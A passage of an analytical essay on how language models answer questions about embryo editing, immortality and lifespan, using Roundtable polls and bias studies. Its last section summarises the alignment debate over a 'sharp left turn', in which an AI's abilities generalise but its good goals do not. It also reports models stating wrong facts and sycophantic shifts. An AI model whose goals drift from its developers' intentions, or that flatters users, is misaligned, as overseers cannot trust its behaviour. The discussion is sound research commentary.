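where *m* is the model's probability for one answer and *h* is the share of people who gave it.

The measure doesn't show which way a model leans. About 19% of Americans in Pew's 2018 survey thought it appropriate to edit a baby's genes for intelligence. A model that gave this answer a probability of zero would be more bioconservative than the public, and one that gave it 38% would be more transhumanist, but both would score 0.81.

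Averaged over all subjects, the models agreed with Americans about as much as Democrats and Republicans agree with each other on climate change. Training on human feedback moved them towards the views of liberal, educated and wealthy people. But the pattern varied by subject, and even the generally liberal models gave some conservative answers about religion. An average over subjects from guns to family life is therefore weak evidence of how models answer questions about embryos, and the models tested are also long obsolete.

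### Editing embryos

The most direct evidence comes from 2026 models on the AI Roundtable, a website run by the company Opper. Users write a question with a fixed set of answers, and several models each choose one and explain why. According to *AI Roundtable*, a guide to the site, models in a poll answer once without seeing one another's answers. In a debate, models that disagree read the other answers and can change their votes.

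Opper's *Should parents be allowed to genetically edit their unborn children* asked six models whether parents should be free to remove hereditary diseases "even if it opens the door to cosmetic genetic selection". The options were to allow genetic editing, allow it only for diseases, or ban it entirely, and all six models chose "only for diseases". The table sorts their reasons for excluding other uses into contingent and principled objections.

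| Model | Contingent objections | Principled objections |
|---|---|---|
| Sonar Pro | Safety, inequality | Violates dignity |
| GPT-5.4 | Inequality, social pressure | None clearly stated |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | Inequality | None clearly stated |
| Kimi K2.5 | Inequality, less genetic diversity | Turns children into products |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Inequality, less genetic diversity | Turns children into commodities |
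| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Inequality | None clearly stated |

Sonar Pro, GPT-5.4 and Grok also mentioned eugenics. That objection is hard to classify because it could be to coercion or, like Sandel's, to designing children at all.

In Opper's *Is genetic editing of human babies to cure or prevent diseases ethical?*, the same six models again all agreed that it was ethical and should be legal. The question didn't mention enhancement, but every model distinguished it from treatment, and most of their answers supported a legal ban on enhancement. The distinction therefore doesn't depend on one user's mention of "cosmetic" selection.

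The models were much less consistent about inequality. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 both acknowledged that access to disease editing might be unequal, and treated this as a reason to regulate it instead of banning it. But they gave inequality as a reason to ban enhancement. The difference may be defensible, since sparing a child Huntington's disease does far more good than adding three IQ points. But neither model made that argument, and the reasons a model gives may not be what determines its vote. None of the six models considered public funding for enhancement, which Bostrom and Ord suggest.

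The way to test whether these reasons determine the models' answers is to ask again, as Sandel does, about an edit that is safe and free to everyone. If inequality is the reason for Gemini's and Grok's answers, those answers should change. The objection to treating children as products should still appear in Kimi's and Claude's answers. If all six models still rejected enhancement, the contingent reasons in the table would seem to have little effect on their answers.

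The votes resemble American opinion in 2018, when most people accepted editing a baby's genes to treat a serious disease and most rejected doing so to raise intelligence. But the models agree with one another far more than people do, and their support for making gene editing legal for disease conflicts with the law in most of the countries that Baylis and colleagues reviewed.

Part of the agreement may come from the answers offered. "Only for diseases" sat between two extremes, so a model that tends to pick middle options would choose it even without any particular view about embryos. The word "cosmetic" also makes enhancement sound trivial. Nobody asked the models specifically about intelligence, although Grok, Kimi and Claude all listed it among the traits that parents should not be allowed to choose.

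Some of the supporting facts were wrong or misleading. Grok called CRISPR a proven technology because US regulators have approved it for sickle cell disease, but that treatment edits a patient's own blood cells, not an embryo. Kimi recommended permitting "somatic editing" for disease, which the user had not asked about. It also described germline editing as the only way to spare a child Huntington's disease, although clinics can usually find an unaffected embryo by testing. Across both debates, only Sonar Pro, which searches the web, explicitly said that embryo editing is not yet safe enough for clinics, so a parent who read the other five answers might well think the technology was nearly ready.

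### Living for ever

Users of the Roundtable have also asked about *furō fushi*, the Japanese phrase for never ageing or dying. In Opper's *不老不死は素晴らしいですか?*, the question is whether this would be wonderful, and 13 of 14 models answered no. Most of the 13 gave more than one reason:

| Objection | Models that raised it | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Life needs an end to have meaning, or would become boring | 11 | Principled |
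| People would have to watch their loved ones die | 10 | Contingent |
| The world would run short of room or resources | 8 | Contingent |

The objection about loved ones is contingent because it would disappear if they had the treatment too. Seven models raised both that objection and the one about room or resources. The two are hard to combine, because an immortal person loses everyone if hardly anyone else is immortal, but the world fills up only if many people are.

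The remaining two votes against immortality should hardly count. Llama 4 Scout misread the question and considered whether an immortal being would be lively. Sonar Pro's answer was mostly that nobody has achieved immortality and that attempts might cause cancer.

The principled objection is close to Kass's. MiniMax M2.5 attributed it to the philosopher Bernard Williams, who argued that an endless life would become tedious. Claude Opus 4 appealed to *mujō*, the Japanese idea of impermanence, and to the beauty of cherry blossoms. The language of the question therefore probably influenced the reasons, but it may not have changed the votes. In Opper's *Human should live forever, they should be immortal*, where the user wrote in English, both models disagreed with the statement, and Claude Haiku 4.5 gave much the same mixture of reasons. All four models also answered "bad" in Opper's *不老不死はいいか?*,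 a question in Japanese about whether never ageing or dying is good.

How bioconservative these models look depends on the wording of the question. They look distinctly bioconservative beside the philosophers in the PhilPapers Survey, who were almost evenly divided on whether they would choose immortality. But when a user asked Opper's panel for the best version of immortality to wish for, GPT-5.4 recommended permanent youth and health, with a reliable way to end one's life at any time. The other models largely agreed, and one described the result as a "genuinely humane extension of life".

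GPT-5.4 voted against immortality in both Japanese polls. This doesn't necessarily conflict with support for ending ageing, because someone can want to stop ageing and still think it terrible to be unable to die. In the larger poll, GPT-5.4 accepted that overcoming disease and ageing was attractive, and OpenAI's o3 called a longer healthy life desirable. A question about never dying is a poor test of whether a model supports radical lifespan extension, because ending ageing would not prevent fatal accidents. A better question would ask about living 300 healthy years, with the right to stop treatment at any time.

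Models sound much more like transhumanists when they make forecasts. Five of six models answered yes in Opper's *Will AI cure aging*. All four models in Opper's *Would AI be able to solve human mortality?* said it could when told to assume that AI far surpasses human intelligence. In Opper's *I was born in 2003*, three of six models expected the user to live to between 130 and 150, and two chose longer lifespans. The models made these predictions even though no drug has yet lengthened healthy people's lives in a trial.

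Answers that predict the end of ageing don't count as support for it, because someone could predict it and dread it. These answers could still affect what a user does. A person in their twenties who expects to reach 140 might save differently, or might take rapamycin now in the hope of living until a better treatment arrives.

### Living a little longer

In *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026) ran a much more careful test, but on ordinary lifespans. They took 28 short life stories and varied details such as income, hardship at work and age at death (60 to 90). They gave 2,907 Americans and GPT-5.4 thousands of pairs of stories and asked, "Which life would you prefer for yourself?"

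Longer lifespans influenced GPT-5.4's choices more than people's. A given percentage increase in lifespan had 1.84 times as much effect on GPT-5.4 as on people when the model had to answer immediately, and 2.02 times as much when it could reason first. Some of this gap arises because people answer less consistently, which weakens every effect in their data. When people saw the same pair of stories again four weeks later, they made the same choice only 74% of the time. GPT-5.4 repeated its choice about 92% of the time without reasoning and 94% with it.

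The researchers removed the effect of erratic answers by comparing the weight on lifespan with the weight on income. GPT-5.4's weight on income was 1.27 times the human one when it answered immediately and 0.89 times when it reasoned. Its value for longevity, relative to the human value, was therefore

immediate answer: 1.84 / 1.27 ≈ 1.45

after reasoning: 2.02 / 0.89 ≈ 2.27

Measured in income, GPT-5.4 valued longer life about 45% more than people did when it answered immediately, and about 127% more when it reasoned first. Only the 127% difference was statistically significant.

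This is slight evidence that GPT-5.4 puts extra weight on longevity. The researchers prompted the model to choose as a person would, to test whether it could stand in for people in surveys. The extra weight may therefore reflect a wrong estimate of how much Americans value lifespan, rather than a tendency of the model's own. The result also isn't evidence about radical extension, since a committed bioconservative could prefer dying at 90 to dying at 60. It does suggest that the votes against immortality don't come from indifference to how long people live.

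### Philosophers' questions

Comparing models' answers to the PhilPapers Survey with philosophers' answers has so far produced little evidence about enhancement. In an informal comparison in January 2025, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5, Grok-2 and DeepSeek-R1 were asked how they would answer 40 of the survey's questions if they had opinions. The 40 did not include the questions on genetic engineering, immortality or uploading.

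The closest question was about a teletransporter, a machine that destroys a traveller's body and builds an exact copy elsewhere. Claude, Gemini and Grok answered that the traveller would survive. GPT-4o answered that the traveller would die, though it also said that personal identity depends on psychological continuity, which the copy seems to have. People who think the traveller survives have less reason to think that uploading kills. It is unknown whether a model's answer about teletransportation predicts its answer about uploading, and the apparent inconsistency in GPT-4o's answers is a reason not to assume that it does.

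David Freeborn, a philosopher at Northeastern University's London campus, gave the 2020 survey to a range of models. The university's *What Philosophical Views do AIs Take?* reports his finding that the models often agreed with one another on questions that divide philosophers. They favoured vegetarianism or veganism over eating meat, and their answers tended to fit clusters of views that Freeborn calls "Bayesian rationalist" and "effective altruist".

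The survey includes questions about genetic engineering and immortality, but the university reports no findings on either. The Roundtable votes on embryos and immortality suggest that models with rationalist or effective altruist leanings don't welcome enhancement, though someone might expect them to because both communities appear in the TESCREAL bundle. Brennan points out that people can likewise share some of a movement's views without accepting all of them.

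Shi and Haupt (2026), in *The Collapse of Heterogeneity in Silicon Philosophers*, had seven models answer 100 PhilPapers questions as if they were each of 277 real philosophers. They gave the models a profile of each philosopher, including their specialisms and where they trained. They scored answers from 0 for rejecting a view to 1 for accepting it, and calculated the variance of the answers to each question. The average variance was 0.062 for the real philosophers, 1.4 to 2.4 times as high as for the models, which ranged from 0.026 (GPT-5.1) to 0.043 (Claude Sonnet 4.5).

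If half of philosophers accept a view and half reject it, the variance is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Dividing that by 1.4 gives the variance of a 77 to 23 split, and dividing it by 2.4 gives that of an 88 to 12 split. If immortality followed the average pattern, simulated philosophers could turn a near tie into a large majority, but the calculation doesn't show which side would win.

The method accounts for some of this. Shi and Haupt set the models to always give their most probable answer. If a model correctly estimates that each philosopher with a certain profile has a 60% chance of accepting a view, it will answer "accept" for all of them. Another complication is that the real philosophers answered only 19% of the questions, mostly in areas they knew, while the models answered 36% to 70%.

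But the models also exaggerated how much specialists in the same field agree, which looks more like stereotyping. A model asked to play a Catholic bioethicist might repeat the position of *Dignitas Personae* every time, although real Catholic bioethicists disagree about some enhancements. Training one model on philosophers' answers to an earlier survey made the connections between its answers more realistic but reduced the answers' variance further, from 0.042 to 0.028.

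These results measure how well models imitate people, so they don't show what a model would endorse when it isn't imitating anyone. They are a good reason not to judge a chatbot's answer about embryos against the answers of simulated philosophers.

### How the question changes the answer

The Roundtable makes every model choose, whereas ChatGPT 3.5 gave no opinion even when offered a five-point scale. The parent wouldn't naturally use either format, and will probably get several paragraphs that lean slightly one way. A forced choice shows which way a model leans but exaggerates how strongly. A model that gave "yes" a probability of 55% and always wrote its most probable answer would vote yes in every poll.

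The unanimous votes on embryo editing are still decent evidence of how models answer those questions. If each of six models had only a 60% chance of choosing "only for diseases", all six would choose it less than 5% of the time (0.6⁶). But the models learned from much of the same text, so their agreement adds little evidence that the answer is right.

The order of the options can also affect a model's answer. Abdel Haq and colleagues forced GPT-5.4 to answer immediately by starting its reply with "I prefer the life of the person in Option" and letting it add a single letter. It favoured whichever story came second, about five times as strongly as people favoured the story that came first. When it could reason, it favoured the first story. The researchers could allow for these effects because they used thousands of pairs, but this isn't possible in a Roundtable poll that asks once, with the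 options in one order.

Larger changes of wording can reverse an answer. In one Opper discussion, six models chose between living a finite human life and remaining digital until civilisation collapsed, and all of them, including Claude Opus 4.7, chose the human life. Yet in Opper's *if you had the chance to stop being a large language model*, Claude Opus 4.7 and three other models declined to become human. Both questions are about AI systems, so the answers are not evidence about human enhancement, but they suggest that any single vote about mortality is poor evidence of a learned value. The disease-only position on embryos has better support, since six models kept to it under two wordings.

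Readers of the Roundtable should also read the answers themselves, because another model writes the summaries. The summary of the debate about parents' rights says that GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro warned against turning children into consumer products, but Kimi wrote that. Gemini objected that a genetic luxury would divide society, which is a contingent objection and not the principled one the summary attributes to it.

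### Agreeing with the person who asks

A chatbot's answer might also depend on what the asker seems to want. A parent who writes "we're excited about giving our child a head start" may get a warmer response than someone who writes "my sister wants to design her baby". If so, answers to neutral survey questions would be a poor guide to the answers people get in practice, because people seldom ask about their own families neutrally.

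Models' answers can shift with the prompt and the conversation, but little of the evidence for this is about enhancement. When Santurkar and colleagues told models to answer as a member of some group, such as Democrats, most moved towards that group's views, though only modestly. Freeborn warns that models often play a role the prompt suggests and may shift under pressure in a conversation. Sonar Pro raised its estimate in the lifespan debate from 100–130 years to 130–150 after receiving the other models' arguments. The change may have been reasonable, since it rated the evidence from two of them as strong, but it is hard to tell whether the arguments persuaded it or it was going along with the group.

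The early test of ChatGPT and Bard varied who was asking about gene editing, but its word counts can't show whether the chatbots changed their stance depending on the asker. A better, inexpensive version would give current models the parent's question with a hopeful, a fearful and a neutral opening, collect many answers to each, and have people judge the stance of each answer.

### Opinions and advice

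Most of these questions are about what society should allow or what would be good in general, but people who consult a chatbot usually want help with a decision. A model's votes on the general questions don't predict how it will respond to such a request. For example, a couple with five embryos and a table of predicted IQs might ask which embryo to implant. A model that would vote to forbid enhancement might explain the scores, rank the embryos and recommend the top one, or it might refuse or steer the couple back to disease risks.

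There is some evidence that models with the same stated view behave differently. The Decoder's *Same prompt, different morals* describes a 2026 benchmark of how models handle ethically difficult requests. Claude Opus 4.7 complied with only 24% of the requests that required breaking a moral rule. Grok 4.2 carried out many requests that other models refused, with little comment on the ethics, and Gemini 3.1 Pro was the easiest to steer. On the Roundtable, slightly earlier versions of Claude and Grok had given the same answer about embryos, supporting strict limits.

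The benchmark didn't test enhancement, and choosing an embryo by its predicted IQ is legal in the United States, so Claude might help the couple. But if the difference carries over to enhancement, two chatbots that both answer a poll against designer babies could respond to the couple very differently. To find out, researchers would have to give models the embryo scores and record their recommendations.

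## Which general tendencies of models favour each side?

Nobody seems to have tested which embryo a model would recommend to a couple, but researchers have measured several general tendencies that could affect its advice. Models give little weight to purity, describe largely secular futures and rate AI highly, all of which might make them more accepting of enhancement. They also tend to prefer doing nothing, which might make them less accepting of it. Hardly any of the studies asked about enhancement, so any link below between a tendency and advice about embryos is an inference.

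### Little weight on purity

Psychologists distinguish the moral foundations of care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity, and later versions of the theory add liberty. Purity, which some psychologists call sanctity, covers contamination, sacredness and ideals of elevated conduct. In *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, Kirgis (2025) gave 21 models 116 one-sentence descriptions of people misbehaving and asked them to rate how wrong each act was from 0 to 4. In one of the purity cases, a man has sex with a frozen chicken before cooking it for dinner.

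A representative sample of Americans had already rated the same cases. On average, the models were more lenient than the Americans about violations of purity, loyalty and authority, and stricter about care, fairness and liberty. The largest gap was on loyalty. Most developers' larger, more capable models were further from the American ratings than their smaller ones.

Neuman, Coleman and Shah (2025), in *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models*, asked models to rank the five original moral foundations by importance. All eight put purity last, below preventing harm and treating people fairly, though their answers still gave it some weight. A common reason for the low ranking was that talk of contamination can stigmatise outsiders.

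The man with the chicken harms nobody, so anyone who thinks he did something seriously wrong has to rely on purity or something like it. In his argument from repugnance, Kass likewise treats horror as evidence. A model that is lenient about disgusting but harmless acts will probably not treat that horror as strong evidence. It may also give little weight to the claim that human life is sacred and so not ours to redesign, at least when nobody has brought up religion.

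Most of the other bioconservative arguments don't depend on purity. Unequal access is an objection about fairness, the risk to the child is about care, and Habermas appeals to freedom and equality. Models give these concerns at least as much weight as the Americans did. So a low weight on purity may change a model's reasons for opposing enhancement more than its verdict. The AI Roundtable votes fit this, because the models that rejected enhancement mostly cited inequality, and none described it as disgusting.

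The weight models give to liberty is harder to interpret. It could favour Bostrom's case for letting people alter their own bodies. But in one of Kirgis's liberty cases, a man tells his fiancée she has to switch to his political party, and a model that objects to this might also object to parents choosing a child's traits.

Models do have the concept of purity. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) examined the internal activity of seven base models and the assistants made from them. For each moral foundation, such as purity, they averaged a model's activity while it read about violations of that foundation, then subtracted its average activity for other cases. The difference is a direction in the model's internal space that represents the foundation. In every base model, these directions helped distinguish Reddit posts that people had labelled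 with a foundation from posts without that label.

Post-training made purity more distinct in one small Mistral model and less distinct in a small Qwen model. A more distinct concept doesn't necessarily have more influence on a model's judgments. But when the researchers added a moral foundation's direction to a model's activity while it answered a moral questionnaire, its answers usually moved towards that foundation. The same technique could test the inference about repugnance. If strengthening purity made a model's answers much more hostile to embryo editing, the low weight it usually gives purity would matter a great deal.

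### Futures with little religion

Models also describe the future in largely secular terms. Lantta's master's thesis, *ChatGPT, describe the future in 2050* (University of Turku, 2025), collected 108 descriptions of the year 2050 from ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek, split equally between requests for possible, probable and preferable futures. The word "religion" appeared three times in the whole collection. Transhumanist themes appeared in 67 descriptions (62%), including gene editing for intelligence, brain-computer interfaces and, in a few cases, uploaded minds.

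That 62% overstates how often the models described enhancement, because Lantta counted space colonies as a transhumanist theme, and these were the most common example. The descriptions were also often critical. In many of them, only the rich would have enhancements.

A model that treats enhancement as an ordinary part of life in 2050 may be less likely to treat an edited embryo as a violation of the natural order, though predicting enhancement is not the same as approving of it. The model is also unlikely to mention God's plan unless the user does, although Americans gave this to Pew as one of their objections.

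Whether a description includes transhumanist themes seems to depend partly on its other themes. Lantta also looked for ecospirituality, the thesis's term for themes such as living in harmony with nature. Lantta counted transhumanist themes in 45% of the descriptions with ecospiritual themes and 71% of those without. So a parent who mentions respect for nature might get a more bioconservative answer than one who mentions progress, even if both ask the same question.

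Models may also represent some religions better than others. Lantta cites a 2024 study by Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues in which models portrayed Christianity with nuance, stereotyped eastern religions, and stigmatised or ignored Islam and Judaism. A religious user who asked such a model about enhancement could get a careful account of Catholic teaching but little about Judaism. That would make religion look more uniformly bioconservative than it is, because the rabbis Kass met strongly favoured longer lives.

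### Favour towards AI

Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026), in *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, tested whether 11 models overrate AI. They first asked the models for advice on what to study, which career to choose, what to invest in and what kind of company to start. The prompts didn't mention AI, but 75% of the lists of five recommendations included it, usually in first place. Recommending AI could be good advice, so they also tested the models on salaries.

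The test used 495 pairs of real American jobs, matched on occupation, state, industry and wage level, in which only one job had an AI-related title. The models estimated each job's salary twice, once with its own title and once with the other job's title. The AI title raised the estimate by about 10%, with every other detail unchanged. In the real records, the AI jobs paid only about 3% more than the jobs they were matched with, so the models exaggerated a real difference.

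This bias matters most for merging with machines, because a model that overrates AI may be more likely to endorse the claim that people need brain implants to keep up with AI. But the model might equally recommend leaving the work to an AI system and avoiding brain surgery. The experiment measured favour towards AI as a field, so it can't show which effect would be stronger. Researchers could find out by describing the same implant to a model twice, once as "AI-powered" and once without the label.

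### Are models optimistic about outcomes?

If models are too optimistic, they could make almost any new technology sound better than it is. Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, looked for optimism in 60 everyday situations, such as whether someone would still be exercising regularly in a few months. They asked each model for the probability of success and, separately, for the probability of failure. The two should add up to 100. The researchers then calculated

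skew = success − (100 − failure)

and called a model optimistic if the average was above zero. By this measure 14 of the 16 models were optimistic, with scores from 4.2 to 16.6. Only Claude Opus 4.6 (−5.1) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (−7.7) were pessimistic.

These labels are misleading. The score equals success + failure − 100, so overestimating failure raises it as much as overestimating success. A model that always gave success 80% and failure 20% would be very optimistic, but its score would be zero. Cho and Koshiyama report that GPT-5.4-mini scores high because it overestimates both probabilities. The table uses the averages they give for six models in a smaller set of runs.

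| Model | Probability of success | Probability of failure | Skew | Success minus failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 57.3 | 55.8 | +13.1 | +1.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54.2 | 55.5 | +9.7 | −1.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 49.8 | 56.4 | +6.1 | −6.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 53.8 | 51.2 | +5.0 | +2.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 48.1 | 55.6 | +3.8 | −7.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 43.4 | 48.9 | −7.7 | −5.5 |

Three of the five "optimistic" models rated failure more likely than success. Claude Haiku and Gemini Pro did so by a wider margin than Claude Sonnet, though Sonnet is the one with the pessimistic score. Nobody knows the correct probabilities for these situations, so the last column can't show whether any model is too pessimistic.

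The benchmark does show that most models overstate the probability of whichever outcome the question names. A parent could therefore get too high a figure whether they ask how likely an embryo edit is to work or how likely it is to go wrong. The effect on their decision would depend on which question they asked.

Context affects the models' estimates more than this slant does. Adding one encouraging sentence to a situation raised the estimates of GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet by 13 to 15 points, while adding a discouraging one lowered them by 7 to 10 points. A couple who pasted in a line from a clinic's brochure might therefore get a noticeably more optimistic forecast.

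Models' writing about the distant future is better evidence of optimism. Most of Lantta's descriptions of 2050 were very hopeful, whereas young people in surveys are pessimistic about the world's future. Models on the Roundtable also predicted that AI would cure ageing. But a hopeful description of 2050 is only weak evidence of how risky a model would rate a particular medical procedure.

### A preference for doing nothing

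Omission bias means judging a harmful act worse than an equally harmful failure to act. To find it in models, researchers have to separate a preference for doing nothing from a preference for a particular outcome. *OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) does this by describing each dilemma twice. In one example, a driver has hit and badly injured a deer. The deer is suffering, and the driver's friend knows how to kill it humanely.

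1. In the first version, the friend waits for instructions. The model has to say whether it would have the friend kill the deer.
2. In the second, the friend is about to kill the deer. The model has to say whether it would stop the friend.

A model that favours putting the deer down should answer yes to the first version and no to the second, and one that favours leaving it alive should do the reverse. A model that answers no both times lets the deer live in the first version and die in the second, so its answers seem to depend more on avoiding intervention than on what happens to the deer. Lee and colleagues count this as omission bias, and they count two yeses as action bias, a preference for intervening.

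They tested eight models on 218 dilemmas and later added five more models. The table gives the results for seven of the 13.

| Model | No to both (omission bias) | Yes to both (action bias) | Same outcome both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 55% | 1% | 44% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 45% | 2% | 53% |
| GLM-4.6 | 25% | 2% | 73% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 18% | 0.5% | 82% |
| Grok 4.3 | 12% | 15% | 73% |
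| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6% | 23% | 71% |
| GPT-4o | 6% | 9% | 85% |

The rate of omission bias averaged 30% for the first eight models and 17% for the other five. These figures are high partly because of how the researchers chose the dilemmas. They had a language model answer 657 dilemmas from each of five philosophical standpoints, such as utilitarianism and care ethics, and kept those on which the standpoints clearly supported opposite outcomes. On a random sample of all 657, the averages were about 17% and 7.5%.

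Larger models had less omission bias than smaller ones in all three families compared. Grok 4.3, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash were more inclined to intervene than to hold back. But doing nothing always meant answering "no", so a model that tends to say no would also appear to have omission bias.

OMIT does not compare models with people, but Lee and colleagues cite an earlier study by Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) that does. It used paired versions of 13 dilemmas and found stronger omission bias in models than in people. Models may therefore exaggerate the human preference for inaction, though 13 dilemmas are too few to estimate by how much.

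### Why this matters for germline editing

Embryo editing is an intervention, and leaving an embryo alone is the default. Suppose an embryo has a 10% chance of developing a serious disease, and an edit would remove that risk but have a 4% chance of causing an equally serious condition. Someone who cares only about the child's health should choose the edit. Someone who counts harm caused by acting as three times as bad would treat the 4% risk as if it were 12% and leave the embryo alone. These figures are invented, and today's methods are too risky to offer such odds, but a model with omission bias could keep advising against editing even after it became safe enough to be worthwhile.

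This bias can look like prudence because germline changes are hard to reverse. Descendants could inherit a mistake, whereas a family that waits can still edit in a later generation, perhaps with better tools. That is a good reason for extra caution, but it is weaker where the child is concerned, because not editing is irreversible too. Once the child is born, nobody can edit the embryo, and somatic editing may not be able to treat the disease. A model that describes only one of the two choices as irreversible is making an incomplete comparison.

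On the Roundtable, all six models supported allowing editing for disease, so omission bias doesn't determine everything models say about it. But the question was about the law, and a model can support a couple's right to edit an embryo while advising them not to.

### Attachment to the status quo

Status quo bias and omission bias usually favour the same answer, but they can favour different ones. If someone already takes rapamycin in the hope of living longer, both biases might favour continuing, because changing the routine would require action. If the prescription ran out, omission bias might favour doing nothing and so stopping, while status quo bias might favour renewing it to keep the routine.

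The evidence that models have status quo bias is weaker. *CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B for four biases in judgment: status quo bias, anchoring on an irrelevant number, neglect of base rates, and reluctance to abandon a sunk cost. Each model saw scenarios with and without something that might trigger the bias. The trigger moved answers by an average of 2.7 to 7.7 points on a 100-point scale, depending on the model. These averages combine all four biases, so status quo bias might account for most of the shift or almost none of it.

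Simple instructions don't reliably remove such biases. In CogBias, prompts designed to counter the four biases made the models about 4% less accurate. Lee and colleagues tried several prompts against omission bias:

- Asking the models to think step by step cut the average rate from 30% to 14%, but it also raised action bias from 6% to 14%.
- Asking them to argue against their first answer raised omission bias to 40%.
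- Asking them to imagine the same situation with the default reversed raised it to 57%.

The last result is surprising, because Bostrom and Ord's reversal test uses a similar exercise to expose status quo bias. Lee and colleagues suggest that models that answer before reasoning go on to rationalise their answer. If so, a user applying the reversal test should ask a model about the two situations in separate conversations and compare the answers.

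### One embryo question, several pushes

Suppose a parent asks a model whether to have an embryo edited to raise the child's expected IQ by three points, with a small risk of serious harm. The table shows how each tendency would likely affect the answer.

| Tendency | Likely push | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Little weight on purity | Slightly towards yes | Disgust at designing a child counts for little, but risk and unfairness still count |
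| Secular images of the future | Slightly towards yes | Enhancement seems normal, and religious objections may not come up |
| Uneven knowledge of religions | Depends on the parent's faith | The model may give a fuller account of Christian views than of Jewish ones |
| Favour towards AI | Probably none | The edit might sound better if the clinic said that AI had designed it |
| Overstated probabilities | Depends on the wording | The model may exaggerate either the chance of success or the chance of harm |
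| Omission bias | Towards no | Editing is an act, and leaving the embryo alone is not |
| Status quo bias | Towards no | Children today are born unedited |

These effects can't be added together, because the studies measured them on different scales and mostly in different models. The last two may matter most for a real decision, since they apply directly to the choice between acting and waiting. In Grok 4.3, though, a preference for acting could outweigh the preference for inaction.

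In a second case, the clinic edits every embryo this way unless the parents object, most parents accept, and a parent asks the model whether to object. The edit, the risk and the child are the same as before, but omission bias and status quo bias now favour going ahead. A model that advised the first parent not to edit and the second not to object would have no stable view on editing for intelligence. Because embryos are not edited by default today, its preference for inaction would look like bioconservatism.

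### Yes in principle, no in practice

A model could say that enhancement is acceptable in general and still advise against every actual use of it. If a user asks whether a safe edit for intelligence would be permissible, the model may well say yes, because the edit is assumed to be safe, it gives little weight to purity, and it isn't being asked to intervene in anything. When a couple asks about their own embryo, the risks are real, someone has to act, and the model would share some of the blame if the child were harmed.

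Models treat some harmful acts differently from others with the same result. Neuman and colleagues asked eight models about a runaway trolley that will kill five people unless someone diverts it towards one person. Seven would divert it, and most of them said this would minimise harm. When the only way to save the five was to push someone off a footbridge, six of those seven refused. Many people give the same pair of answers and can defend them, because pushing someone uses that person as a means to save the others. Still, the answers show that a model's stated principle can be a poor guide to what it will recommend when the act is more direct.

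A small pilot by Cho and Koshiyama seems to show the same gap in practical advice. Seven models rated the importance of the opportunities and the risks in ten situations, and how strongly they would recommend acting and not acting. The researchers concluded that all seven rated the opportunities as more significant than the risks, but that six gave cautious recommendations.

However, the scores come from the same formula as before, so they show whether each pair of ratings added up to more or less than 100. The ratings for opportunities and risks added up to between 116 and 142, so the models rated both as important. In six models, the recommendations for acting and not acting added up to between 30 and 87, so these models hedged on both options. Hedging isn't the same as advising against action, but the effect on a couple deciding whether to edit an embryo could be similar, because the embryo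 stays unedited if they can't decide.

While embryo editing remains unsafe, a model can accept enhancement in principle and advise against it in practice without contradicting itself. To test whether the advice depends on the risk, someone could describe the same edit with lower and lower risk and see whether the model ever recommends it. If it always gives a new reason to wait, its acceptance of enhancement in principle makes no difference to its advice.

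## Does wide coverage in text settle what a model should value here?

A model that accepts enhancement in principle may never recommend it to a real couple, so it matters whether the values a model learns in training carry over to new situations. Some AI researchers expect they mostly will, partly because developers train models on text about almost everything. Enhancement is a hard test for that argument because much has been written about it and the writers disagree.

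### The comparison with evolution

The argument is a reply to a warning drawn from human evolution. Natural selection favours genes that spread, and for most of human history wanting sex was enough to spread them. Then people invented reliable contraception, and many now have sex without wanting children. Pessimists about AI conclude that training can likewise produce a system that behaves as intended only in conditions like those of its training. The optimistic reply runs roughly like this:

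1. People's behaviour came apart from what selection favoured because the modern environment is unlike the one that shaped them.
2. Developers train language models on text about almost every subject, so users seldom bring them a truly new situation.
3. Training a model to act a certain way in one situation makes it likelier to act similarly in similar ones.
4. So the values a model learns in training should mostly carry over to its use.

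Much of this comes from the AI researcher Quintin Pope's *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), though Pope does not go so far as to claim that users seldom bring anything new. Pope also thinks the comparison with evolution is worse than the first premise suggests. Each brain learns within one lifetime, so ancient and modern humans are more like two systems trained on different data than one system moved to a new environment. A chatbot, by contrast, is the same system in training and in use.

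*How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, which the philosopher Joe Carlsmith wrote shortly before he joined Anthropic, adds another difference. Selection could not have made people care about spreading their genes as such, because until recently nobody had the concept. A language model learns early in training what people mean by honesty and helpfulness, so developers can aim at those concepts. Carlsmith accepts that a model can understand honesty without being motivated by it, but thinks the understanding makes the motivation more likely. He also points out that models' good behaviour has so far carried over fairly well to somewhat unfamiliar inputs.

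### Why others expect values to fail

Nate Soares (2022), in *A central AI alignment problem*, predicts a "sharp left turn", when an AI's abilities suddenly extend far beyond its training but its good behaviour does not. He argues that an AI can learn the same lessons about thinking accurately from many different tasks, while nothing comparable pulls its goals towards the ones its developers wanted. People reached the Moon although evolution never selected them for rocket engineering, but their intelligence didn't make them want as many descendants as possible. Soares imagines a company that trains its AI on moral dilemmas, gets correct answers and wrongly concludes that the problem is solved, so sensible answers about embryos from today's chatbots would not reassure him.

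Pope replies that the human leap in ability had a special cause. Pope estimates that a brain makes about 1.2 billion learning updates in a 20-year generation. Before culture, nearly all of that learning was lost when the person died. If culture passes on even one part in 10,000, knowledge accumulates about 100,000 times faster than through genes. AI developers don't discard learning on that scale, so Pope sees no reason to expect a similar leap in AI. *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* objects that understanding why something happened once doesn't make it useless as evidence. That is fair, but a single case that differs from AI development in several known ways is still weak evidence.

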